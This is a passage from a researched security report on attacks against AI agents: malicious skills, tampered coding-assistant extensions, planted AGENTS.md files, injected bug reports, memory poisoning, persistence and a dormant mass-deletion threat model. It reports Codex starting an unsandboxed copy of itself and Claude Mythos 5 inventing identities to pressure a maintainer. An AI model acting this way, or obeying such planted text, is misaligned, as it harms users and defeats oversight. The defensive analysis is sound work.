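| Liu and colleagues, summarized by Pandey and colleagues | 98,380 skills | Automated screening, then running 4,287 suspicious skills | Malice confirmed after running the skill | 157 (0.16%) |
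| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 skills from three marketplaces | Automated flagging, then human review of a sample of the flagged skills | A harmful function hidden behind a legitimate one | 82 (0.06%) |
| ESET, reported by Expert Insights | About 900,000 skills | Vendor analysis | "Directly malicious", separate from about 25,000 suspicious skills | Over 3,000 (about 0.3%) |
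| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 listings from two marketplaces | A language model read every file | A threat score of 0.70 or more | 206 (3.3%) |

The two lowest figures are minimums, because Liu and colleagues ran only the skills that had looked suspicious in the first screening, and the reviewers in the other study examined only some of the flagged skills. Koi's figure is the highest, but it comes from one new marketplace during an attack campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc.

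Pandey and colleagues' 3.3% is based on a model's verdicts, and they do not report how many of the flagged skills were really malicious. Another 132 listings were suspicious. About a third of all listings with any sign of a threat contained offensive security tools, which a professional tester might install on purpose. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* separates such tools from hidden attacks, which helps explain its much lower figure. To look for missed threats, Pandey and colleagues read 140 randomly chosen benign listings in full and found none. Their sample left out the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone used.

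A rising count of malicious skills can be misleading when the number of skills scanned also rises. According to Paubox, ESET's count of malicious skills rose from around 600 to more than 3,000 between March and May 2026, while the number of skills it scanned grew from 60,000 to nearly 900,000. The malicious share therefore fell from about 1% to 0.3%. The marketplaces may have become cleaner, or ESET may have begun scanning marketplaces with a lower share of malicious skills.

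Except on ClawHub in early 2026, the evidence suggests that deliberately hidden attacks make up well under 1% of listings. A user's chance of installing one differs from that share because installs are concentrated in popular skills. Zenity (2026) reported another malicious skill that went undetected for several months, collected more than 250,000 installs and entered a major marketplace's top 150. Pandey and colleagues found no consistent link between popularity and safety. More popular skills had a lower rate of threats on ClawHub, but there was no trend on the other marketplace, SkillsMP.

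### Scanning, review and signing

Marketplace scanners catch some attacks, but a determined attacker can get past them. The security company Trail of Bits reported in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) that its hostile test skills passed ClawHub's checks, a scanner from Cisco and all three scanners on skills.sh. Three of the four test skills took less than an hour to make. Four skills are too few to estimate how often scanners fail, but they show that getting past a scanner can take little work. An attacker can keep altering a skill and testing it against a scanner until it passes. Trail of Bits also submitted improvements to Cisco's scanner, but these did not stop the test skill that relied on persuasive wording.

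*SkillsMetric* (2026) tested static analysis, which examines a skill without running it, on 2,000 benign skills and 266 malicious ones that the researchers had made. Attacks in code set off several of the checks, but attacks in ordinary language produced weak signals or none, because the same instruction may be harmless in one skill and harmful in another.

A stricter scanner also produces more false alarms. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) combined 13 public sources into a test set of 9,740 skills. Detectors trained on examples caught most malicious skills but also flagged many unfamiliar benign ones. Off-the-shelf scanners raised fewer false alarms but missed far more attacks. Trail of Bits found that even Anthropic's official skills for Office files load code in a way that would normally suggest malware.

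Scanners often give conflicting results. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared ClawHub's own verdicts with those of three scanners. Pandey and colleagues report that the comparison covered 67,453 skill versions and note that the scanners' outputs are not directly comparable. One tool may check for hostile intent while another checks for excessive access, so a harmless skill with broad permissions can pass one and fail the other.

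ClawHub strengthened its checks after the campaigns of February 2026 and began blocking downloads of skills flagged as malicious. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts and deleted the skills after Unit 42 reported them. These five cases can't show whether the new checks reduced the number of attacks that got through.

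Zenity argues for running each skill in a contained environment with fake credentials and watching what it does. This can expose a harmful download that does not appear in the skill's files. But a test covers only what the agent does during that run. Pandey and colleagues ran nearly all the skills in their sample and saw about one in twelve use system commands, although half appeared able to. They also found a group of skills with a setup script that never ran during the test. A test of the Paperclip copies could likewise have missed the attack if the agent had no reason to install Paperclip.

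Trail of Bits recommends that organizations choose the skills their agents may use, pin the versions and control who can update them. This advice is based on practice with ordinary software rather than a measured comparison of skill marketplaces. Following it would have kept out the Paperclip copies if the reviewers had checked who published them, or if they had pinned a clean version and the agent had verified the pin.

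There is less evidence on signing than on scanning. A signature would not have stopped the Paperclip attacker, who controlled the publishing account and could have signed the altered files. Signing would help more when an intruder takes over a genuine author's repository but doesn't get the signing key, as long as the agent rejects unsigned changes.

Removing a listing does not remove the copies users have already installed. Zenity warned that the Paperclip instructions might remain in other repositories and on users' machines. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) found that skills spread largely through copying, which marketplaces do not track. If the hotel agent had installed one of the Paperclip copies, the travel company itself would have to find and delete it, then check whether the skill had changed anything else.

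## Entry through coding assistants

The travel company's coding assistant helps write the software for the company's other agents, so an attacker who controls the assistant may be able to change the orchestrator's instructions, the payment agent's rules and the list of outside agents the system is allowed to call.

The assistant usually runs under the developer's own account, so it can read the same files, passwords and cloud keys as the developer. It also reads text written by strangers, including bug reports. The developer saves the assistant's work to the company's repository, an automated process builds it, and the company's servers run it. That work includes ordinary code and the plain-language guidance for the hotel agent's behavior. A hostile sentence in that guidance has the same effect as prompt injection, except that the hotel agent receives it as the operator's own instruction.

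An attacker can tamper with a coding assistant's software, plant text that the assistant obeys, or get the assistant to install or write hostile code. Tampered software runs regardless of what the model decides, so a more careful model doesn't protect against it. The model's judgement and the prompts that ask the developer for approval both affect whether planted text succeeds. An assistant that installs a hostile package may be doing exactly what the developer asked.

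### The altered Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Its users can install extensions from a marketplace, including one for Claude Code. On October 29, 2026, an attacker put altered copies of that extension on the marketplace, labelled as versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. They stayed there for about 11 hours.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, traces the attack to records of old coding sessions. Cursor had shared these records with Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it. Fireworks exposed the access key Cursor had issued to it, and the attacker used the key to copy the records. A few of the records still contained credentials. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, found more credentials there, and used one to place the altered extension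 on the server that delivers marketplace downloads. Coding assistants handle passwords as they work, so their session records can be as sensitive as the passwords themselves.

According to Cursor's *Security notice* from the day of the attack, the extension collected details about the user's machine and tried to install a back door for remote login. The login would have failed on most machines because the attacker's code contained errors and the extension lacked administrator rights. The extension still added the attacker's login key, installed programs meant to keep the back door open, and sent the machine's details to the attacker.

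At most 5,000 users received the altered extension, based on how many requested the affected versions that day, and far fewer are likely to have had a working back door. Cursor found no changes to other extensions, to the Cursor editor or to its official updates. Anthropic's own release was also clean, as was Open VSX, the public registry from which Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions. Bot Mutiny's *Cursor* (2026) relays a correction from the news site BleepingComputer, which found that only Cursor's marketplace had distributed the altered extension. Early reports had also named Open VSX, npm (the main public index of JavaScript packages) and Microsoft's marketplace.

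The original in Open VSX was intact, so comparing the two copies would have revealed the change. The Plugin4Shell flaw also arose because software did not check whether it had received the right files.

There is no sign that the attacker reached other agents. The security groups Phorion and OpenSourceMalware found that the attacker had added a malicious loader to the start of one file and left the rest of the extension unchanged. Claude Code would have kept working as usual, and its model would have received no hostile instructions. The attacker used a trusted assistant to deliver an ordinary back door. If the back door had worked, it would have given the attacker the developer's own access, which could include the code for every agent the developer maintains.

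### Amazon Q and a tampered security scanner

An earlier attacker had tried to make the assistant itself delete users' files and cloud resources. In July 2025, the attacker exploited a badly configured build process to add a prompt with these instructions to the public code of the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code, a widely used editor. Amazon then shipped the prompt to users in version 1.84.0.

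Amazon confirmed that it had distributed the hostile code, but said that a syntax error had kept it from running and that no customer resources were affected. The extension had more than 950,000 installs at the time, but that figure covers all versions, not just the altered one. Nobody reported that the prompt had reached any other agent.

Amazon's users and most of Cursor's escaped harm because the attackers made mistakes. Neither case is evidence that the safeguards around the assistant would have stopped a competent version of the same attack.

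A tampered extension can exploit a coding assistant even if it isn't part of that assistant. Attackers altered the Open VSX extension for Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua, and added prompts for coding assistants already on the machine, according to Cyber Security News' *Threat Actors Exploit OpenVSX Aqua Trivy with Malicious AI Prompts*. The article advises users to look for signs that someone had launched any of five assistants with their usual restrictions loosened. The attackers in this case did target other agents, but the article's advice does not establish how many assistants followed the prompts.

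### The planted file in the Downloads folder

Many coding assistants load an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, at the start of every session and treat it as trusted guidance. A project's developers use the file to explain how to run tests or which tools to prefer. The assistant looks for the file in the folder where the user starts the session, so anyone who can put a file there can give the assistant instructions.

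In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described such a file, an AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. Most of it read like routine engineering guidance, but near the end it included a request for the coding assistant to install a known malicious package. Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, and its software blocked the installation before any code ran. Nobody knows how the file got into the folder.

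A website may have put the file in the Downloads folder. A web page can start a download without a click and choose the file's name and contents. Operating systems restrict downloaded programs for this reason, but they treat text files as harmless. In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, David (2026) reports that BleepingComputer tried the firm's demonstration page in several browsers. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a notification, while Brave asked for approval first. The user still has to start an assistant in the Downloads folder, perhaps to sort its contents or work on a file they have just saved.

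Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding assistant in the Downloads folder. If each customer is a company, one employee could be enough to put it in that half, so the share of developers who do this may be much lower. Customers started Claude Code there more than 1,300 times, according to the firm's figure in *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code*.

### Forever Security's tests of Codex and Claude Code

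The firm then ran the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Codex followed the instructions in more than 90% of attempts. It added a hostile tool server to its own settings. Those settings apply to every project on the machine, so the next Codex session in any folder would have loaded the server.

In most of these attempts, the researchers replaced the malicious package with a harmless program that opened a calculator. They ran the real package once. The 90% figure therefore measures how often Codex obeyed the file, not how often malware took over a computer.

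Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that in this case blocked network access. During the attack, Codex started a second copy of itself with the sandbox and approval prompts turned off. David writes that the planted file contained instructions to do this. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, instead quotes the firm as saying that the model wrote the setting itself. If Cornelißen is right, the model bypassed a safeguard on its own to finish what it treated as a legitimate setup task. In either case, the sandbox failed because Codex could start a process outside it.

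To test Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file containing a request for Claude to send its traffic through a supposed company gateway, which was really their own server. When Claude made the change, the server received the user's login token, which let the researchers use the account. The server could also reply in place of the model and send commands for Claude Code to run.

Cornelißen reports that Claude changed the setting in about half of the attempts and that the researchers got code to run within the same session in about a fifth. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* gives about half as the rate for running code at all. Both could be accurate if nearly every redirected assistant obeyed the server in a later session. Claude Code often refused to change the setting, and it usually needed the user's approval to do so.

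These results suggest that an approval prompt stops some attacks, and a user who approves everything automatically would lose that protection. They don't show how much safer Claude Code is than Codex, because the files and goals differed.

The confirmed evidence is therefore one planted file on one customer's machine, with no known victim. The hostile settings would have affected later Codex sessions, but the firm did not report the attack spreading to anyone else's agents.

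### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic have anything to fix

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the research. Both already advise users to start their assistants in a project's own folder. Forever Security says that the assistants worked as designed and that "there is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch."

A vendor could reduce this risk by making the assistant ask before it follows an instruction file that is new to the folder, or by making it ignore such files in the Downloads folder. Asking would help only if users read the file, which in this case was 13 kilobytes of mostly sensible engineering advice. Ignoring instruction files in the Downloads folder would be more reliable, but it wouldn't help when a hostile file arrives as part of a project the developer has chosen to open.

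The risk extends to folders inside Downloads. Cornelißen notes that Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md files in September 2026 and also looks in the folders above the current one. If a developer unpacks a project into a subfolder of Downloads and starts the assistant there, it could still read the planted file.

### Bug reports, setup guides and project settings

An attacker without access to the developer's disk can plant hostile text where the assistant will fetch it. The security firm Tenet tested this with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Many applications expose the address to which they send these reports, so an outsider can submit a false one. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, Tenet wrote reports whose made-up instructions for resolving the error directed the assistant to run a test package.

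Assistants at more than 100 companies ran the package. It was harmless, but a malicious one could have run with the developer's permissions. This result is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because the assistants belonged to real companies. By June 17, 2026, Tenet had also identified 2,388 organizations that were possible targets because their reporting addresses were exposed.

Setup guides are harder for an assistant to treat with suspicion, because developers often ask it to follow them. These guides legitimately contain commands to run, so a command that uploads a file may look like one more step. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes tests in which hostile steps in such guides led assistants to send sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases, which was the highest result rather than a typical one.

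Inspecting the project itself may not be enough either. Mozilla's 0DIN security programme demonstrated an attack on Claude Code from a repository that appeared clean, reported in eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026). The attack could give an attacker remote control of the developer's machine, but the demonstration had no victims.

Criminals have also used project settings. Google Cloud describes a project presented as a coding challenge, with a malicious settings file in its Cursor folder. Opening the project could cause the computer to download and run code from elsewhere. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to an attacker it was already tracking. Security scanners had missed the file for several days. Google doesn't give a number of victims or show that the attack reached other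 agents.

### Packages that nobody had registered

A coding assistant can also install a malicious package by following legitimate documentation. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, a guide to the site for AI systems, which may name software packages to install. If nobody has registered one of those names, an attacker can register it and publish malicious code under it.

*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a search of 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Guides on 120 of the sites, or about 2%, pointed to at least one package or domain name that nobody owned. The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that reported back when a machine ran them, and the first report came within an hour.

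The sites' owners had no hostile intent and the text contained no trick, so a filter for prompt injection would have found nothing. The assistant would have needed to check who owned the package and how long it had existed, as a careful developer should.

### Cline and the second agent

On February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of the command-line program for Cline, an open-source coding assistant, on npm. The release's installation script also installed another agent, OpenClaw, on developers' machines. Cline's maintainers confirmed the unauthorized release and replaced it after about eight hours, by which time the package had about 4,000 downloads. Some of those may have come from automated systems, so the number of people affected is uncertain. The incident did not affect Cline's editor extension.

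OpenClaw is a legitimate agent, and this was the genuine version. The harm was that developers got a powerful agent they hadn't asked for and might not notice. There were no confirmed reports that the attacker later controlled these copies.

The theft of the token may also have involved an agent. Eight days before the release, the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed a weakness in the agent that sorted Cline's incoming bug reports. An attacker could write a report title that made the agent run commands, and could then reach the project's publishing tokens. Cline fixed the weakness and tried to revoke the tokens, but left one active. Khan said someone had found his test and used it to attack the project.

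If so, one injected sentence subverted an agent in Cline's development process, which led to an altered coding assistant that installed a third agent on users' machines. Of these cases, this is the closest to the danger facing the travel company, where the assistant's work also ends up inside other agents.

### Miasma and the assistants' settings

The 2026 Miasma campaign used a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026), from the security vendor Tenable, analyses Miasma as a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through public software registries. Tenable's researchers examined malware from real attacks.

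An infection begins when a developer, or a coding assistant setting up a project, installs a hostile package. The package's setup script runs automatically. The worm steals credentials and searches the developer's home folder for the settings of coding assistants it recognizes by name. Miasma's toolkit covers 15 coding tools.

Claude Code and Gemini CLI can run chosen commands automatically at the start of each session. The worm adds itself to those commands, so it runs without the model's agreement. For Cursor and GitHub Copilot, it adds text to files that the model reads as guidance, including a request not to mention the command to the user, which the model might refuse.

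The worm then uses stolen GitHub tokens to put the altered settings into every repository those tokens can change. A colleague who opens one of these repositories may start the worm on a second machine without installing the original package. Miasma can therefore reach other assistants on the same computer and those of other developers. Tenable does not report how many victims there were or how often an assistant, rather than a person, installed the first package. It also describes no case in which the worm altered agents that serve customers, such as a booking or payment agent.

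The attackers also prepared for AI-based scanners. Tenable found the hostile code inside a long comment full of requests about weapons of mass destruction. A scanner built on a language model may refuse to read such a file, and an operator who mistakes the refusal for a clean result would let the package through.

NVIDIA's researchers have demonstrated a simpler version of the same combination. In their test, a hostile package wrote a startup instruction file, which Codex then followed. An attacker who gets one package onto the machine can therefore influence all the code the assistant writes afterwards.

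### Hostile code written by the assistant

A hijacked coding assistant could write hostile code or instructions itself. If a developer asked it to repair the travel company's hotel search, it might also add a sentence to the payment agent's instructions that allows a new payee. The addition would reach the company's servers with the rest of the repair, under the developer's name. None of the attacks on Cursor, Amazon Q, Cline or Forever Security's customer is known to have involved an assistant making such an addition.

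In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 also tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Bot Mutiny reports that the model invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

At the travel company, a developer who reviews the repair might catch the extra sentence. This is more likely if the company keeps each agent's instructions in a separate file, because a repair to the hotel search should not then need to change the payment agent's file. A second coding assistant reviewing the repair would be less likely to catch the sentence, because the change may contain text written to persuade that assistant too.

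## How a compromise outlasts the session that caused it

A developer who catches a coding assistant obeying hostile text will probably close the session. That clears the text from the model's input, and the model keeps nothing between sessions. But the assistant may already have saved something that brings the text back, perhaps in its instruction file, memory or settings. Security engineers use the term persistence for a compromise that survives the session, restart or clean-up that should have ended it.

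### Where a compromise can survive

In the travel-booking system, an attacker could leave something behind in eight places.

| Place | What the attacker leaves | When it takes effect again | Who trusts it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup instruction file | Text that looks like the operator's guidance | At the start of each session | The agent | Restoring a known good copy |
| An agent's memory | A false fact, preference or procedure | When a later task resembles it | The agent, as its own experience | Deleting the entry and its copies, or rebuilding the memory |
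| Shared knowledge base | The same, in a store that several agents read | When any of them looks up the subject | Every agent that reads the store | Rebuilding the store from entries with a known source |
| Settings and tool-server registrations | A command, a hostile server or a changed address | At startup, often before the model reads anything | The agent's software | Restoring the settings and checking each server |
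| Credentials | Often nothing, because the attacker has only copied a key | Whenever the attacker uses the key | The service that issued it | Revoking the key |
| Registry entry | A hostile listing or a changed address | When an orchestrator next looks for an agent | Orchestrators that use the registry | Correcting the entry and any saved copies |
| Sub-agent | A copy of its parent's memory | For as long as the sub-agent runs | The sub-agent | Cleaning the parent, then replacing the sub-agent |
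| Operating system | A program that starts by itself | At login or restart | The computer | Removing the program, or rebuilding the machine |

Replacing the language model does not clean any of the places where an agent keeps information. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) therefore advises operators to rebuild each one from a source that the agent could not have altered.

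### Startup instruction files and settings

Li and colleagues point out that an agent can't tell whether the user or a skill wrote a line in its startup instruction file. If a hostile skill adds a line, the agent will follow it even in sessions that never use the skill, and uninstalling the skill doesn't remove the line.

Some agents reload such files more than once a session. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) reports that OpenClaw adds the file describing its character and limits to the model's input at every call. By default, OpenClaw also starts working on its own every 30 minutes, so a hostile line can take effect without anyone opening a new session. In laboratory tests of AgentWorm, an attack that spreads between agents, hostile text in OpenClaw's startup file survived every restart the researchers tried.

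Settings can take effect before the model reads anything. Li and colleagues describe two weaknesses that the security firm Check Point found in Claude Code. One let a malicious project run commands at startup, before Claude Code asked the user whether to trust the project. The other let a project's settings send all the agent's traffic, including login tokens, to an attacker's server.

Criminals have used settings this way on real machines. Mini Shai-Hulud, the worm that Miasma is based on, compromised about 323 npm packages in May 2026, according to Matsuoka. Like Miasma, it added a startup command to Claude Code's settings, so it started stealing credentials again with each new session.

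A tool-server registration can also remain after the text that caused it is deleted. If a user had deleted the planted file in Forever Security's test, the hostile tool server would still have been in Codex's settings.

### Credentials, registry entries and the operating system

An attacker who steals a credential may leave nothing on the company's systems to delete. If they have copied the flight agent's key to an airline's service, they can use it from their own computer until someone revokes it. Reinstalling the flight agent won't stop them unless the company also changes the key. Credentials are easy to overlook. Cline's maintainers, for example, left a publishing token active when they tried to revoke the exposed ones.

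A registry entry is also separate from the agent it describes. If an intruder changes the address in the flight agent's entry to point to the intruder, other agents that look up the flight agent will keep sending work to the intruder even after the company reinstalls the flight agent.

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, tested whether a compromise could persist in the operating system. They instructed an OpenClaw sub-agent to run a program disguised as a music file and set it to start at login. The sub-agent did both, and the program ran again after a restart. Deleting the agent would leave such a program running. The researchers had given OpenClaw command-line access and issued each instruction themselves, so the test shows what an agent's permissions allow, but not how often an attacker could get an agent to use them this way.

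### How a false entry gets into memory

An agent's memory is text that its software saves outside the model. Before a new task, the software usually searches the memory for entries related to the request and adds them to the model's input.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways an agent writes entries to its memory. It may obey an explicit request to remember something, even one that comes from a web page rather than the user. It may follow a standing instruction to save whatever seems important. It may condense a long conversation into a summary. Or it may turn a finished task into a procedure for next time.

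In each case, the agent can later treat a stranger's text as its own knowledge. Dash and colleagues found no robust way in current systems to track where stored entries came from. Filters for prompt injection can miss the attack because the hostile text may contain no command. For example, a false statement that a hotel has changed its bank account looks the same as a true one.

Saved procedures can also get worse with use. Hermes, another open-source agent, refines its procedures as it works and treats each error-free run as evidence that the steps are sound. If one step is malicious, Hermes may build later versions around it.

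### Experiments on memory poisoning

Memory poisoning succeeds only if the agent saves the hostile entry, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured these steps separately for six models available in spring 2026. They hid text in documents such as news articles and legal filings, asked an assistant to process them, and checked whether it had saved a false memory about the user. They then began a new conversation without the document.

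The models differed most in what they saved. When the false memory was meant to change an agent's later actions and the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.4 saved it in 97% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%. But once a relevant entry was in the model's input, Sonnet acted on it 60% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 89%. Sonnet's advantage therefore came mainly from rarely saving the entry, and would be much smaller if the entry got into memory some other way.

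The study's headline range of 60–89% for agents' actions excludes attacks that failed earlier. Over the whole sequence, attacks succeeded 3–66% of the time when the later task was related to the false memory, and 0–5% of the time when it was not.

The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result confirms that the problem exists in real products but doesn't show how often such attacks typically succeed. Stricter instructions helped some models. With one set of instructions, Kimi K2.6 saved about 6% of false memories about preferences and beliefs, down from 95%, but it saved about 65% after the researchers adapted the attack to the defence.

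Dash and colleagues obtained broadly similar results with OpenClaw and Hermes. On average, the agents saved the hostile content in about 50% of attempts, and the success rate for retrieving it later was about 41%. The agent that wrote and searched its memory more readily was easier to attack. These figures are lower than those for MINJA, an earlier attack whose developers reported inserting entries more than 95% of the time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that MINJA was tested in largely idealized settings.

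The most recent study, *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026), follows an attack through many sessions. The researchers ran an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna through sequences of ordinary tasks in travel, banking, office work and messaging. They added hostile text to a single tool result, usually in the first session, and did not interfere again, so any later effect had to come through the agent's memory. They compared five memory systems, first with ordinary hostile text and then with text that another model had tuned to each system. In further runs, the memory already held about 48 harmless conversations.

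The table gives the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session.

| Memory system | What it stores | Ordinary text | Tuned text | Memory already full of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full records | 39% | 67% | 45% |
| Graphiti | A network of facts | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | Layers of memory, one always in view | 17% | 51% | 0% |
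| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 15% | 40% | 22% |

The last column isn't directly comparable with the others, because those runs also mixed the four kinds of task. But Yang and colleagues found that the earlier conversations lowered the rate of later attacks per task in every system, compared with mixed tasks alone. When the software searches the memory, it can retrieve harmless entries instead of the hostile one. An agent may therefore be most vulnerable when it is new, or when someone has just wiped its memory during a clean-up.

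Graphiti's figures are low even though it saved the text in nearly every run. Its searches return short facts about how things are related, and these often left out the hostile part. In one banking run, the store still held the full text, although the search didn't return it. An operator who checks only what the agent retrieves could miss such an entry, and it might surface if the company later changed the search method.

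### A notebook that several agents share

A shared store gives one false entry more readers. Ge defines the attack for a knowledge base *K* that *n* agents use. The attacker adds an entry *k\** designed so that a search for a particular subject, *q\**, returns it:

*k\** ∈ Retrieve(*K* ∪ {*k\**}, *q\**)

Any agent that searches for *q\** in the same way receives the false entry, even if it never saw the hostile web page or email. Ge adds that an affected agent may write more false entries as it works, which would create a feedback loop.

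Ge did not test that loop, and there is less evidence on shared stores than on private memories. Dash and colleagues excluded memories shared by several users, and Yang and colleagues studied one agent at a time. MINJA comes closer to testing a shared store, because its attacker only had to send the agent queries, and the resulting entries affected the agent's answers to victims' later queries.

Yang and colleagues measured copying within a single memory. With the tuned text, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved any hostile material received at least one copy that the agent had made since the attack. With ordinary text, the range was 18% to 40%. The benchmark never saved retrieved entries directly, so the copies came from what the agent said and did after reading them. Deleting the original entry would have left those copies in memory.

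### The flight agent goes wrong again

Suppose on Monday the travel company's flight agent reads a hostile notice on a small airline's website. The agent writes in the shared notebook that this airline requires passport details to be sent to a checking service before booking. The service belongs to the attacker. On Wednesday an employee notices the transfers and traces them to the flight agent.

The company stops the agent, deletes its conversations and reinstalls its software. It also restores the instruction file, issues new credentials and blocks the hostile web page. The flight agent is now clean, and a test booking with a large airline works normally.

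On Friday a customer asks for a route that only the small airline flies. The agent searches the notebook for that airline, as its designers intended, and finds Monday's note. The note looks like something the company learned from experience, so the agent sends the passport details again. It then records the completed booking, including the supposed check, as an example for future bookings.

The attacker has done nothing since Monday, but the employee may conclude that the reinstallation failed or that the attacker has broken in again. Even if the employee finds and deletes the original note, Friday's record can still mislead the agent. The hotel agent may also have repeated the requirement in its own notes.

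To stop this, the company has to remove every note derived from Monday's. That is manageable if the notebook records which agent wrote each note and what that agent had already read. Otherwise the company may have to restore a copy from before Monday and lose the legitimate notes written since. Restoring a backup from Tuesday would bring back the hostile note. Matsuoka warns that both backups and other agents can cause reinfection, and advises against reconnecting restored agents to unchecked shared data.

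### Sub-agents that inherit a compromise

When an orchestrator creates a sub-agent, some software copies the orchestrator's entire memory to the sub-agent. A May 2026 study by Cai, Zhang and Hei models what happens if that memory is already compromised.

Let *m(a)* be the memory of agent *a*. The attacker adds hostile content ε to it:

*m(a)* ← *m(a)* ∪ {ε}

If *a* creates a sub-agent *b* with a full copy of its memory, then *m(b)* = *m(a)*, so *m(b)* also contains ε. The same happens when *b* creates a sub-agent of its own, so hostile content in the orchestrator's memory reaches every agent descended from the orchestrator.

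This result holds only if the software copies the parent's whole memory into each new sub-agent. It also applies only to sub-agents created after the attack, since the copy is made when the sub-agent is created. The model describes which agents hold the hostile content but doesn't predict which will act on it.

Timing also matters for clean-up. If *a* creates *b* on Monday and the company removes ε from *a* on Wednesday, *b* still has the copy of ε it inherited on Monday. Cai and colleagues propose a shared log of withdrawn information that each sub-agent would have to check before using inherited information. Someone would still have to identify ε before adding it to the log.

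To test whether sub-agents inherit instructions, the researchers gave OpenClaw's main agent a rule to read out a particular file whenever a message contained a certain word. They then had it create a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When they sent the word to the sub-agent, it read out the file, although nobody had told it about the rule. They successfully repeated their attacks on models from five companies.

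These were individual demonstrations, without success rates. The rule was harmless and came from the agent's operators, so the agent had less reason to resist it than an attacker's instruction. The researchers didn't test whether a sub-agent keeps hostile content after its parent has been cleaned. In a related test, a sub-agent changed a file that the main agent had already read, and the main agent still recorded the file as safe. This shows that agents can work from outdated information, but the model's prediction that ε persists in a sub-agent remains untested.

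Sub-agents inherit less in Agent Zero and Hermes, two other systems the researchers examined. They start with instructions written for a specific role, so hostile content reaches them only if the parent includes it. Many sub-agents also last for only one task. The risk of persistence is greatest with long-running sub-agents that receive a full copy.

### Compromises that wait

A dormant compromise has no visible effect until some condition is met. For example, a false note about refunds may do nothing until a customer cancels. An attacker doesn't need to write a special trigger, because a memory search tends to return entries related to the task. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested agents' actions, the software retrieved the false memory for 94–98% of related tasks but only 13–18% of unrelated ones. An entry on a rare subject could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

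*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases. Some cases used a single openly harmful memory entry, some used several entries that were misleading only in combination, and some used a dormant entry that mattered only in a particular situation, such as preparing a monthly financial report. Without defences, the models gave the response the attacker wanted in 55–67% of all cases. Checks made before saving an entry stopped many of the openly harmful ones but were much less reliable against the other two kinds.

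To examine the dormant cases, the researchers measured how much a single entry changed the model's response. If *r* is the response with all the retrieved entries and *r*₋ᵢ is the response without entry *i*, the entry's influence is the difference between them:

Δᵢ = *d*(*r*, *r*₋ᵢ)

They calculated this in the situation that activates the entry and in a normal one, then subtracted:

activation shift = Δᵢ(trigger) − Δᵢ(normal)

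A large positive result means the entry has little influence on ordinary tasks but a strong influence once the condition holds. A check at the time of saving can't detect this difference, because the condition hasn't yet arisen. The travel company's test booking on Wednesday had the same limitation because it went through a large airline, so the hostile note never came up.

### Which steps of a large dormant attack have been shown

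In an August 2026 analysis, Matsuoka considers a much larger attack, in which agents at many organizations carry the same hidden rule and a later message makes them all delete whatever they can reach. Matsuoka calls this "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its leaders. The analysis combines published evidence and reports no new experiments.

Six conditions always apply in this scenario. A hidden rule is present (*I*), it survives until needed (*D*), and something activates it (*T*). The agent has the authority to act (*A*), that authority covers important data (*W*), and recovery fails to contain the damage (*U*).

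The attack must also reach many agents. A widely used model or add-on could contain the rule from the start (*R*ᵢ), or an attacker could plant it later in agents' memories (*R*ₛ). Either route also requires a way to send the activating message to many agents (*R*ₜ). Alternatively, the attack could spread from agent to agent (*R*ₚ). With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the whole attack requires:

*I* ∧ *D* ∧ *T* ∧ *A* ∧ *W* ∧ *U* ∧ [(*R*ᵢ ∧ *R*ₜ) ∨ (*R*ₛ ∧ *R*ₜ) ∨ *R*ₚ]

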